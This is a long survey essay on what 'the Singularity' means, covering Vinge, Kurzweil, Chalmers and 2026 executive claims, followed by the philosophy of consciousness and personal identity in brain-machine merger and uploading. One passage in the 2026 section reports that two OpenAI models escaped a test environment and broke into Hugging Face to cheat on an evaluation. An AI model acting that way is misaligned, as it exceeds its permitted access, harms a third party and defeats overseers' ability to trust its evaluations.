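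In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued for two weeks about Vinge's Singularity on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who hoped technology would let humans overcome their biological limits. One question was whether humans could understand beings smarter than themselves at all.

Hal Finney, a programmer, argued that humans might predict a few simple things about posthumans while missing nearly everything in their thoughts. He was responding to a popular analogy in which posthumans are as far above us as we are above insects, which seems to imply that we would understand nothing about posthumans. Insects probably don't understand anything, so Finney thought it fairer to ask whether the crude model of the world built into an insect still works when humans are around. Often it does. Butterflies flee from large animals, including people, and lice and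 cockroaches have thrived in our company.

But most of Finney's examples are insects that did well. Instinct didn't help the species whose marshes people drained, and lice had thousands of generations to adapt to humans. The analogy makes partial prediction plausible, but people might not be able to predict what they most need to know.

The economist Robin Hanson wanted a claim precise enough to test. He read Vinge as saying that progress speeds up as the processors that do the thinking get faster. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, while human brains ran at the same speed. He added that computers had then become vastly faster without much change in the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might still be doing too little of the world's thinking to matter. Hanson calculated that if computers came to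 do most of that thinking and kept improving at the same rate, the economy would double perhaps every two years, growing 41 percent a year. He still wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

In reply, Vinge reduced his point to two claims: superhuman intelligence looked achievable if technical progress continued, and it would bring forms of progress harder to understand than any in the past. He said this left the world afterwards completely open. Hanson answered "O.K. Uncle," but complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans." The complaint was fair, because Vinge's two claims commit him to so little that they are hard to refute and don't support any particular future, including a merger.

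Vinge gave odds, which he called foolish. He thought a very sudden takeoff in widely distributed computer systems was most likely. The second most likely outcome was that no Singularity would happen because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification was only third, tied with the gradual growth of a global superorganism of people and machines.

Another member, Michael Lorrey, argued that nobody would ever reach the Singularity, because people would become more intelligent as they approached it and see further, so the horizon would recede. Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human might see it that way. But he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, or even between a goldfish and a human. He also thought the word "horizon" suggested that the same traveller would arrive on the other side. One could call a child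 an enhanced embryo, he wrote, but the description doesn't seem to fit. When Kurzweil assures people that those who merge will experience no rupture, he assumes the continuity that Vinge questioned.

### Three schools that contradict one another

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had also argued with Hanson on the list, later sorted the competing ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one (Yudkowsky 2007). He called Vinge's school the "Event Horizon"; it is labeled "prediction horizon" in the table.

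| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies | Kurzweil |
| Prediction horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict it at all | Vinge |
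| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can create still smarter minds | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, and intelligence surges far past the human level | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Kurzweil's timeline of 2000, for example, described life in 2099, but his forecast is worthless if the strong claim about the horizon is true and people cannot see past it. His smooth curve also conflicts with an intelligence explosion. The curve is based on how fast human engineers improved computers, so its dates would be too late if machines took over the engineering and worked faster.

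Yudkowsky illustrated the horizon with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To predict its moves, you would have to play as well as it did. But a spectator who couldn't predict a single move could still predict that it would beat an amateur. If you know what a mind is trying to achieve and how good it is at that, you can predict something about the result, so "absolutely unpredictable" is too strong.

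An intelligence explosion can include people but does not need them. Yudkowsky imagined users of brain-computer interfaces designing the next generation of interfaces. Forethought, a research organisation, by contrast describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its software, chip technology and chip production. It distinguishes three kinds of explosion by how many of these loops they need. All three loops could run without anyone connecting a brain to a computer.

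### Nine meanings and one exponent

In 2010 Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted nine meanings. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, added six to Yudkowsky's three:

- technology that helps to improve technology, whether or not anyone becomes more intelligent
- the arrival of superintelligence, by whatever route
- a phase transition to a new form of organisation
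- a crisis that follows when growing complexity makes society unstable
- the inflexion point of an S-curve, where change is fastest and begins to slow
- infinite progress in a finite time, which few people, if any, think plausible

Modis, Kurzweil's long-standing critic, appears on the list as a proponent of the inflexion point, so he could say that a Singularity is happening while denying everything Kurzweil expects from it. Merger is not on the list, and the closest entry is the phase transition, which includes posthumans succeeding humanity.

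Sandberg also reviewed mathematical models of growth. One equation shows how much can depend on a single number:

dX/dt = gX^φ

X is the stock of knowledge, g sets the initial speed, and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Growth is exponential if φ is 1, slower if φ is below 1, and hyperbolic if φ is above 1. If knowledge starts at 1 and at first grows by 5 percent a year, the formula reaches infinity after 200 years with φ at 1.1, 40 years with φ at 1.5, and 20 years with φ at 2. Sandberg concluded that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

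Bloom's figures for computer chips, an 18-fold rise in research effort for a two-millionfold rise in density, allow a rough estimate of φ. If twice the effort produces twice the progress, the exponent is about 0.8 for a research staff of fixed size, which is too low for an explosion. But if the researchers were machines whose number rose in proportion to chip density, the exponent would be about 1.8. Sandberg likewise expected extremely rapid growth if people could copy minds, as they could with AI. The calculation leaves out experiments, factories and anything else that might cause delays, but it shows how Hanson could be right about the past and wrong about a world with machine researchers.

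### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers thought that academics had neglected the subject because it seemed so speculative. In a 2010 paper for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Chalmers used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion and set out the case for one, so that opponents would have to say which step they rejected:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
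2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence.
4. So there will be superintelligence.

He defined superintelligence as a mind at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two. He said disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention could stop the process.

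He defended the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight. The second premise requires a method of making AI that people can keep improving to produce more intelligent AI. Sexual reproduction doesn't qualify, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation doesn't either, because a better emulation is only a closer copy of the brain. Machine learning qualifies, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

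The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered this his most crucial assumption. If humans build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, and each machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the forty-ninth machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the humans. As with Good's argument, there may be no explosion if the gains keep shrinking.

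Chalmers replied that small differences in design ability tend to produce much larger differences in the systems designed, and that more intelligent designers would find new methods when the old ones ran out. Both claims are plausible, but neither establishes how large the gains would be. He added that the argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. It works equally well for a specific ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, provided that other abilities improve along with it. He thought the ability to do science was more likely to improve in this way than the ability to be happy.

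A teacher in one of his audiences parodied the argument by suggesting that a superteacher could train even better teachers, who would train better ones still, causing a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, perhaps because every pupil has a human brain with a limited capacity. Defenders of the argument can say that machines have no such fixed limit, but a merged person would still have one, at least in the biological part. Chalmers expected enhancement that kept a biological core to be "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion".

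### How the commentators divided

The journal published 26 commentaries, which Chalmers sorted in his 2012 reply. About four, including Kurzweil's, endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely. Another eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected the idea outright. He left out one, which was about consciousness.

Only three of the seven outright sceptics engaged with Chalmers's premises in detail. Most of the seven doubted that AI would reach the human level, because it would lack understanding, a body or a culture, or because the brain is too complex to emulate. The AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked the third premise, arguing that ever smaller improvements would converge on a limit. Chalmers was disappointed that nobody concentrated on the proportionality thesis. The count therefore shows how a group of invited authors felt about the idea, but it is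 little help in judging the argument's weakest step.

Hanson, a mild sceptic, complained that the conclusion was too weak to be significant, since rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, so 300 years would add only 90 points, far less than the difference between a mouse and a person.

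### Four outcomes for humans

Chalmers concluded that superintelligence will exist, but this leaves open what would happen to people. He saw four possibilities. In extinction, humans die out. In isolation, they live apart from the machines, perhaps in a virtual world. In inferiority, they share a world with machines that surpass them. In integration, they become superintelligent themselves.

Only integration involves a merger, and the biological brain might not remain part of it. Chalmers thought that to match the machines, people would probably have to give up their biological core entirely, by replacing the brain gradually or by uploading. He preferred integration because extinction is obviously bad, isolation would cut people off from progress, and inferiority could make their lives less significant. These reasons make a merger desirable but don't make it more likely. Vinge was equally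 noncommittal in his notes for a talk, *The Technological Singularity* (2010), where he wrote that we may "create (or become)" creatures that surpass us.

### Altman's gentle Singularity

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used several of these meanings in a short essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. He began with the prediction horizon: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He then forecast systems with novel insights for 2026 and robots doing real-world tasks for perhaps 2027. These forecasts are hard to reconcile with a horizon beyond which nobody can see.

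He then described an intelligence explosion, but only in a "larval" form. People were using AI to speed up AI research, which he distinguished from an AI rewriting its own code with no human involved. Fortune (2025) omitted this distinction when it reported that humanity had passed "the event horizon" at which AI begins to improve itself.

Altman's essay relies most on accelerating change. He wrote that exponential progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but is "one smooth curve". An exponential curve looks this way from every point, so people in 1925 could have said the same. The Singularity is gentle in this account because nothing distinguishes it from the rest of the curve. The essay also includes merger. Altman wrote that "the merge happens slowly", and expected that some people would probably decide to "plug in" while many lived much as before.

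### The declarations of 2026

Elon Musk announced the Singularity more than once. In a podcast reported by LaPresse (2026) in January, he said that "we have entered" it, described it as the irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence, and compared it to an event horizon. His definition combines acceleration, superintelligence and the prediction horizon. Yet he still placed one part of it in the future. In Davos that month, he said that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of 2026 and would come no later than 2027, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026).

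Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, reported that by early February Musk was calling a new social network for AI agents the beginning of the Singularity. This use is closest to Sandberg's phase transition, if a network of agents counts as a new form of organisation. Electrek (2026) points out that Musk had predicted human-level AI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026. In November, according to a news item reposted by srmanuel (2026), in *Welcome to the Singularity*, he wrote that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", but he also welcomed people to the Singularity because of a claimed safety improvement in Tesla's driving software. Using the word for a driving software improvement does not fit any of the nine meanings.

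Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more cautious. In May he told an audience that we are in the "foothills of the singularity". He explained afterwards, in Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in". By that definition the Singularity is already here, though "foothills" suggests that most of it is still to come. La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis* adds that he expects fast, incremental improvement with no single day of arrival, followed by a world that nobody can predict with certainty. His version of the Singularity is therefore accelerating change that leads to a prediction horizon.

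In July Altman said on a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity." ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), took him to mean that AI can now improve itself, which would be an intelligence explosion. But The Indian Express, in *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, reports that he described an exponential curve with no single turning point, as in his essay. That is accelerating change, and there is good evidence for it. In *AI singularity explained*, Shivam cites METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI agents can complete at least half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. That length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026, doubling about every three months.

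Most of the experts Shivam quotes were judging claims about an intelligence explosion, not what Altman said about the curve. The computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that Altman expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy, who had also written one of the commentaries on Chalmers, said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, because current systems cannot keep learning as they work. As he put it in The Week, it is "always their first day at the job". All three can be right without contradicting Altman's claim.

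Altman spoke just after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. The incident added loss of control to the word's meanings. The author James Barrat agreed with Altman because he thought AI had already "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson, a technology analyst quoted in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), replied that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models had been pursuing a task people gave them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

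The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that the Singularity will happen at a single identifiable moment. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that AI has advanced much further on some than on others. This is a good objection to the idea that machines will cross a threshold all at once. It is weaker against an intelligence explosion, because Chalmers's version requires only one ability that amplifies itself and other abilities that improve with it.

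### News reports that define it as merger

News organisations also disagree about the word. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* defines it as the prediction horizon, the threshold beyond which humans cannot predict the technology's advance. Reports about Kurzweil usually define it as a merger. Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) describes it as the idea that man and machine will merge as the next stage of evolution. In Hungary, ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) describes it as the fusion of human and artificial intelligence. In Romania, Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* mentions the merger in its headline but defines the word in its text as the point after which technology moves too fast for anyone to imagine what follows.

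Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Croatian reprint from November, says that the singularity is when man and machine merge. By that definition, Altman's remark in July would mean that people had already merged with machines. But in his 2025 essay, Altman had mentioned fast connections between brains and computers only as something that might arrive around 2035.

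## Whether a mind with machine parts would be conscious, 1980 to 2026

Kurzweil expects that machines will eventually do nearly all of a merged person's thinking. The merger is worth having for that person only if they remain conscious, meaning that it still feels like something to be them, as it feels like something to taste coffee. Suppose artificial parts can do a neuron's work but don't produce experience. Someone who gradually replaced their brain with such parts might slowly stop experiencing anything, while still chatting with friends and telling their doctors that all was well. Whether the result would be the same person is a separate question, and it hardly matters if the result isn't conscious.

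Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, divides theorists into two camps. Functionalists think a mental state depends on how a system is organised and not on its material, so chips organised in the right way could be conscious. Biological theorists think consciousness is essentially biological, so no set of chips could be conscious. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He concedes that nobody has any idea how silicon could produce experience, but points out that nobody knows how neurons do it either. His reply removes one prejudice against chips, but the two cases still differ, because people know from their own experience that neurons can produce consciousness.

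In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves like a conscious person but experiences nothing. According to Chalmers's 2012 reply to his commentators, Kurzweil considers zombies "scientifically irrelevant" because nobody could observe the difference. That attitude is little help to a patient who wants to know whether she will still be conscious after the operation, though it may be reasonable for a scientist studying other people.

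### Searle's room and Searle's chips

The American philosopher John Searle argued that a computer cannot understand anything just by running the right program. He directed his argument at software that answers questions about short stories. Such a program can take a story in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, and answer that he did not eat the hamburger.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined carrying out a computer program by hand. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching some shapes with others. People outside pass in more Chinese, and he follows the rules and passes shapes back. Unknown to him, they are asking about a story, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that he has everything a computer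 running the same program has, and concluded that the computer doesn't understand either.

Some researchers replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and worked outside the room, the whole system would be inside him, and he would still know no Chinese. This answer does not settle the question, because part of a person can do things that the person cannot. For example, the visual areas of the brain work out distances even in people who know no geometry.

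The Chinese room is an argument about programs, and it concerns understanding more directly than experience. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that thinks. He held that a thinking machine needs causal powers equal to the brain's, which a program alone does not supply. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he allowed that a thinking machine made of silicon might be possible. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he was more pessimistic and called it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon alone could duplicate the causal powers of neurons. He added that this was a factual claim that reasoning alone could not establish.

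In that book he told a story much closer to the merger. You are going blind because your brain is deteriorating, and doctors plug silicon chips into your visual cortex. Your sight returns, but the deterioration spreads and the doctors keep adding chips, until you can hear them rattle when you shake your head. Searle described three possible outcomes:

- Your mental life continues exactly as before.
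- Your experience shrinks to nothing while your behaviour stays the same. You want to cry out that you are blind, but you hear your own voice telling the doctors that you see a red object.
- Your mental life continues but you become paralysed, and the doctors discuss unplugging you.

Searle concluded that either behaviour or consciousness can exist without the other. If he is right, reports from many satisfied patients would not show that brain implants preserve experience, because a patient could give the same report without having any experience.

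### Chalmers's replacement argument

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, used a similar story to argue that the chips would be conscious. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) He relies on the idea of a functional duplicate. To describe a system's functional organisation, you list its parts, the states that each part can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on one another and on signals from outside. A functional duplicate of your brain has the same organisation, in enough detail to behave exactly as you would, but may consist of something else. The argument runs as follows:

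1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a silicon duplicate of your brain would have no experience.
2. Surgeons could turn your brain into that duplicate one neuron at a time, using chips that respond to every input exactly as the old neurons did. Your organisation and behaviour would never change.
3. You are conscious at the start and, by the supposition, not at the end. So your experience must either vanish suddenly at one replacement or fade over many.
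4. Sudden disappearance is implausible.
5. Fading is implausible.
6. So the supposition is probably false, and your experience would stay throughout.

If experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron with a chip would take you from seeing a vivid scene to experiencing nothing. Surgeons could switch all your visual experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. Chalmers thinks this would require a jump in the laws of nature unlike any other we know of.

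To test the idea that experience fades, Chalmers imagines Joe, a man halfway through the process, at a basketball game. Joe says that the uniforms are bright red and yellow, the crowd is deafening and his head is throbbing. If his experience has faded, he actually sees a tepid pink, hears a distant rumble and feels the mildest twinge. Joe would then be conscious and think as clearly as anyone, but he would be wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing and could never find out. Chalmers thinks it far more likely that Joe's experience is as rich as ever.

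Unlike Joe, Searle's patient notices that he is going blind but fails to say so. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could be the thought "I can't see anything," unless beliefs are independent of what happens in the brain. The remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done in a healthy brain, where they support thoughts about a red object, and Searle would hardly attribute the horrified thoughts to the chips. This is a strong reply to the story as Searle told it, but it doesn't rule out a version in which the patient's experience fades and he never notices.

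People often present the argument in a weaker form. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) describes it as an induction in which replacing one neuron makes no difference, so replacing them all makes none. The same reasoning would prove that one grain of sand is a heap, since removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. Chalmers avoids this mistake. He accepts that there could be intermediate cases between full experience and none, but argues that people in those cases would be too strange to be plausible.

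The argument also applies to much more than chips. Chalmers replaces the neurons with tiny people who pass signals to one another, then gradually reduces their number until one person does all the work and keeps written records. The result is close to Searle's room. Chalmers concludes that this system would be conscious, although the person working in it would not have its experiences. Some readers will take this conclusion as a reason to reject one of the argument's premises.

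### Could you be so wrong about your own experience?

Chalmers's case against fading depends on the premise that a rational, attentive person cannot be badly wrong about their own experience. Some people who go blind after brain damage seem to be exceptions, because they insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning, unlike Joe's, is impaired. Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the philosopher Ned Block disagrees. Block objects that if Joe's experience has faded, his reasoning is impaired too, because the processes that should make him aware of the fading are misfiring. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because he has the same organisation as a healthy person, but the dispute is about whether organisation is all that matters.

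A second thought experiment faces a similar problem. Chalmers imagines a silicon copy of one circuit in your brain and a switch that lets either circuit take over. If silicon gave you blue experiences where neurons gave you red ones, flipping the switch would make an apple change colour in front of you without your noticing, which he finds absurd. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, sees nothing absurd in introspection missing a real change if the front of the brain still receives exactly the same signal.

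Mogensen has a subtler reply, in which experience neither vanishes nor fades. If a bronze statue of Aristotle were replaced with gold one speck at a time, at some point there would be no definite answer to whether it was a bronze of Aristotle, but it would never become a fainter bronze or a bronze of somebody else. Similarly, if experience is one particular pattern of brain activity, the pattern stays the same as chips replace neurons, but it becomes unclear whether it still counts as *brain* activity. There would then be no definite answer to whether Joe was having his vivid experience, but he would have no other experience, such as a dim one that he mistook for a vivid one.

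This requires two controversial assumptions. The first is that consciousness can have borderline cases, which Chalmers and Searle have both doubted. The second is that parts of the brain have experience only as parts of the whole pattern. Without the second assumption, surgeons could replace only the neurons that handle vision and create a man who definitely hears the crowd, sees nothing, and swears that he sees everything. Mogensen shows that a biological theorist can reject the argument without believing in people like Joe, but not that the biological theory is true.

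### Whether perfect duplicates are possible

The argument also assumes that a chip could respond exactly as a neuron does. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the British neuroscientist Anil Seth gives reasons to doubt this. Neurons communicate partly through nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Some neurons apparently also fire to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their metabolism. To copy that behaviour, a chip would need something like a metabolism. In a January 2026 essay, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth concludes that the argument "fails at its first hurdle."

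Chalmers had conceded in 1995 that his principle doesn't apply to silicon if silicon cannot duplicate what neurons do. The principle is only that a perfect duplicate, if there is one, has the same experience. In 2012 he added that an uploaded brain need not be an exact copy, as long as each part matches the original to within roughly the brain's own background noise. That is a more realistic goal, and Seth's examples do not rule it out. But nobody knows which details are noise and which matter to experience.

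Seth's objection also slightly eases the original fear. The case against Joe's fading depends on his functioning staying exactly the same. Imperfect chips would change how a patient thinks, so if experience faded there might be symptoms, and the patient could ask the surgeons to stop. The danger would come from a device that engineers had tuned to keep speech and behaviour normal without preserving what used to happen inside the brain.

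### Simulated sugar

*Mind uploading* (Pigliucci, 2014) replied directly to Chalmers. Pigliucci's best-known objection is that a simulation of a process need not be the process. A computer model of photosynthesis produces no sugar, however accurate it is, and a model of a brain might likewise produce no experience. The blog post *Massimo Pigliucci’s pessimistic view of mind uploading* (2014) answers that brains evolved to produce movement, and that a simulated brain connected to a robot would produce real movement. It would, but the dispute is about whether the simulated brain would produce experience.

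Chalmers accepts that simulating something does not always reproduce it. A simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends only on how a system is organised. Pigliucci's example therefore raises the question of whether consciousness is more like wetness or computing, and Chalmers chooses computing because of the replacement argument.

The objection is stronger against software running on a distant machine than against a chip in the brain. Chalmers's first chips receive and send real electrical and chemical signals. The equivalent for photosynthesis would be an artificial leaf that makes sugar. Pigliucci also thinks that only experiments can show whether silicon neurons would work as well as carbon ones. John Danaher, who reviewed the exchange for IEET, agrees that this is a serious obstacle. Engineers can check an artificial heart because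 everything a heart has to do can be observed from outside, but they cannot check a mind for experience this way.

### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, is an alternative to both functionalist and biological theories. It ties consciousness to a system's physical wiring rather than the function it performs. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), measures roughly how much a system affects itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. Two switches that each copy the other have some Φ, because cutting the connection between them would remove an influence that runs both ways. A chain of switches that passes signals in only one direction has no Φ, however complex its output.

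According to the theory, an ordinary computer running a perfect simulation of a brain would not be conscious as the brain is, because it would still have the wiring of a computer. Gradual replacement would preserve experience if each chip sat where its neuron was and had the same physical connections. But in one version that Chalmers describes, tiny devices send each neuron's work by radio to a computer. The patient would behave the same either way, but on this theory the radio version would end experience.

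Critics answer with the "unfolding argument". Engineers can replace a network that has loops with a one-way network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The theory classes the first as conscious and the second as not, although no test of their behaviour could distinguish them. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) argues that functionalist theories have a similar problem, because a program can be replaced with a shorter one that computes the same function. A theory that classes the two programs differently has no difference in behaviour to support it, while a theory that classes all such programs alike depends only on behaviour and becomes trivial.

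Chalmers says that somebody could in principle install his switch and flip it, but that we already know they would report no change. A trial would therefore not settle the matter. Experiments on ordinary brains, for example under anaesthesia, can still favour one theory over another, but researchers would then have to extend the favoured theory to silicon, which those experiments did not test.

### Seth's case for life

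Seth also gives a positive reason for tying consciousness to living bodies. He thinks that perceptions are the brain's best guesses about the causes of its sensory signals. Some of these guesses are about the body itself, such as its heartbeat and blood oxygen, because a brain's main job is to keep its body alive. Moods and emotions are how this regulation feels from the inside. The regulation extends to the chemistry of each cell, which constantly rebuilds itself. Seth suspects that experience depends on this process, and a computer has no comparable need to keep itself going.

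Seth acknowledges that he has no decisive argument and that his is a minority view. He also notes that everything most people agree is conscious is alive, but this is weak evidence because all these creatures are related and share many other features, such as neurons. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. If machines could have them too, Seth's reasons would not rule out a conscious machine, and engineers could use those reasons to decide what kind of machine to build.

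### Adding to a brain is different from replacing it

The replacement argument applies only when a new part does exactly the job of an old one, though futurists often use it to reassure people about merging in general. Kurzweil's cloud connection would leave the brain in place and add to it. The enlarged system would not duplicate anything we already know to be conscious, so we cannot use the argument to infer what that system would experience.

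Chalmers's switch story does cover one kind of addition, a spare circuit that does nothing until someone flips the switch. He remarks of the idle circuit that "I might as well have eaten it." So adding hardware to a head doesn't by itself add experience. A useful addition has to change what the brain does, which changes its organisation.

Replacing neurons could take away experience that a person already has. Adding a part while leaving the neurons working normally is less likely to do that, but the new part might contribute no experience of its own. The main views disagree about both risks.

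| View | Chips replace neurons | Cloud software joins an intact brain |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Experience stays if the chips are exact duplicates | The software could share in the experience if the whole is organised in the right way |
| Searle | Experience stays only if chips have the brain's causal powers | Running a program is not enough to add any |
| Integrated information theory | Experience stays if the physical wiring does | Ordinary computers would add almost none |
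| Seth | Exact duplicates are unavailable, and experience probably depends on living tissue | The brain stays conscious and the software probably does not become so |

Even if functionalism is true, a conscious cloud system might have its own experience, separate from yours, as the person at the other end of a phone call does. The two would share one experience only if they were connected in the right way, and a lot of connected processing is not enough. The cerebellum, for example, contains most of the brain's neurons, but the rare people born without one are still conscious.

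Mogensen describes a widely held view that the right connection might be one in which distant groups of neurons synchronise their activity and settle on one shared representation of the world. If this is correct, the brain and the cloud would have to form that representation together, each continually changing the other, rather than just exchange questions and answers. Distance need not prevent this, since a signal can travel through optical fibre to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away and back in about 10 milliseconds, less time than many brain rhythms take to complete a cycle.

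Integrated information theory sets a stricter condition. When two systems overlap, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. A brain connected to the cloud would therefore share one experience with it only if the two together had more Φ than the brain alone. If the connection were weak, the brain would remain a separate mind that received information from the cloud.

A close connection between brain and cloud could create a new problem for anyone who thinks experience must be a pattern of *brain* activity. As more of the shared pattern ran on chips, it would less clearly count as brain activity, as with the statue that slowly turns to gold. On this view, a loosely connected cloud would be safer than a fully integrated one, which is the reverse of what Kurzweil promises.

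The user might be unable to tell which kind of connection she had. If the cloud worked out an idea unconsciously and delivered it to her neocortex, she would experience the idea arriving, much as people do when a forgotten name comes back to them. She would say that her mind had grown, and she would be right about its abilities. But if only her brain were conscious, multiplying her computing power by a million would improve her thoughts without enlarging her experience. If her neurons later died, the cloud could keep up her side of a conversation without having taken over the neurons' functions, so the replacement argument would give no assurance that anyone was still conscious.

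## Whether the merged person would still be you, 1971 to 2026

Even if functionalism is true and every chip in a merged brain supports experience as well as the neuron it replaced, the person who wakes up after the operation could be somebody else. That person will remember your childhood. But if they are not you, the surgeons have ended your life rather than extended it, and have given your memories to a stranger who will not notice any difference.

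### Exactly alike, but not the same person

Chalmers distinguishes likeness from survival by imagining a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. Either could be killed while the other lived, and Chalmers would not survive through his twin. Philosophers call the two qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but not numerically identical, meaning one and the same.

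The replacement argument for conscious chips therefore cannot settle who survives. It shows at most that a duplicate with your organisation would have experiences like yours, and the twin has that organisation without being you. Likeness isn't necessary for survival either. You are one and the same person as a child in an old photograph whom you barely resemble, so something else has to connect the two of you. Philosophers have four main accounts of what it is:

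- On biological accounts, you survive as long as your organism stays alive or, in some versions, as long as your brain does.
- On psychological accounts, you survive as long as there is someone whose memories, intentions and character descend from yours in the right way.
- On the closest-continuer account, which the American philosopher Robert Nozick developed in 1981, you are whichever later being continues you most closely, provided that it is close enough and has no equal rival.
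- On the further-fact account, being you is something over and above every physical and psychological connection. Having a particular soul would be one example.

Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34 percent favoured a psychological account of personal identity, 17 percent a biological one and 12 percent a further fact. The philosophers also considered a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter, and 38 percent called this survival while 31 percent called it death. Among those who favoured a psychological account, 67 percent chose survival, compared with 12 percent of those who favoured a biological one. In the 2020 edition, which included a question about uploading itself, about twice as many philosophers chose death as survival.

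### Parfit's branching cases

In 1971 the British philosopher Derek Parfit published a paper arguing that people care about the wrong thing when they ask whether they will survive. His best-known case is an operation in which surgeons divide a brain and put each half into a different body. In his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the bodies belong to the patient's two identical brothers, and two people wake up, each with the patient's memories and character.

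Both believe that they are the patient. They can't both be right, because Lefty and Righty would then be the same person, and they are two people. Nothing favours one over the other, so it seems that the patient is neither. But if Righty's half of the brain had died on the operating table, anyone who holds a psychological account would say that the patient survived as Lefty. Parfit asked, "how can a double success be a failure?" Righty's waking up next door does nothing to Lefty, yet it seems to mean that the patient has died.

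Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, which comes in degrees, and not identity. He still thought that a later person is you if they are psychologically continuous with you and no branching has happened. But in his view the patient loses nothing that matters if he can't say "that will be me", because he gets everything worth having in ordinary survival, twice over.

Ralph Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, uses Parfit's comparison between persons and nations to explain the idea that continuity comes in degrees. Someone could know everything about England's people, laws and territory before and after the Norman conquest of 1066 and still have to decide how much continuity to require before calling it the same nation. If persons are like this, there may be no answer to whether you would survive having half your brain replaced. Parfit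 found the idea comforting. He wrote that death only means that later experiences will lack certain connections to present ones, and that when it is described this way, "my death seems to disappear."

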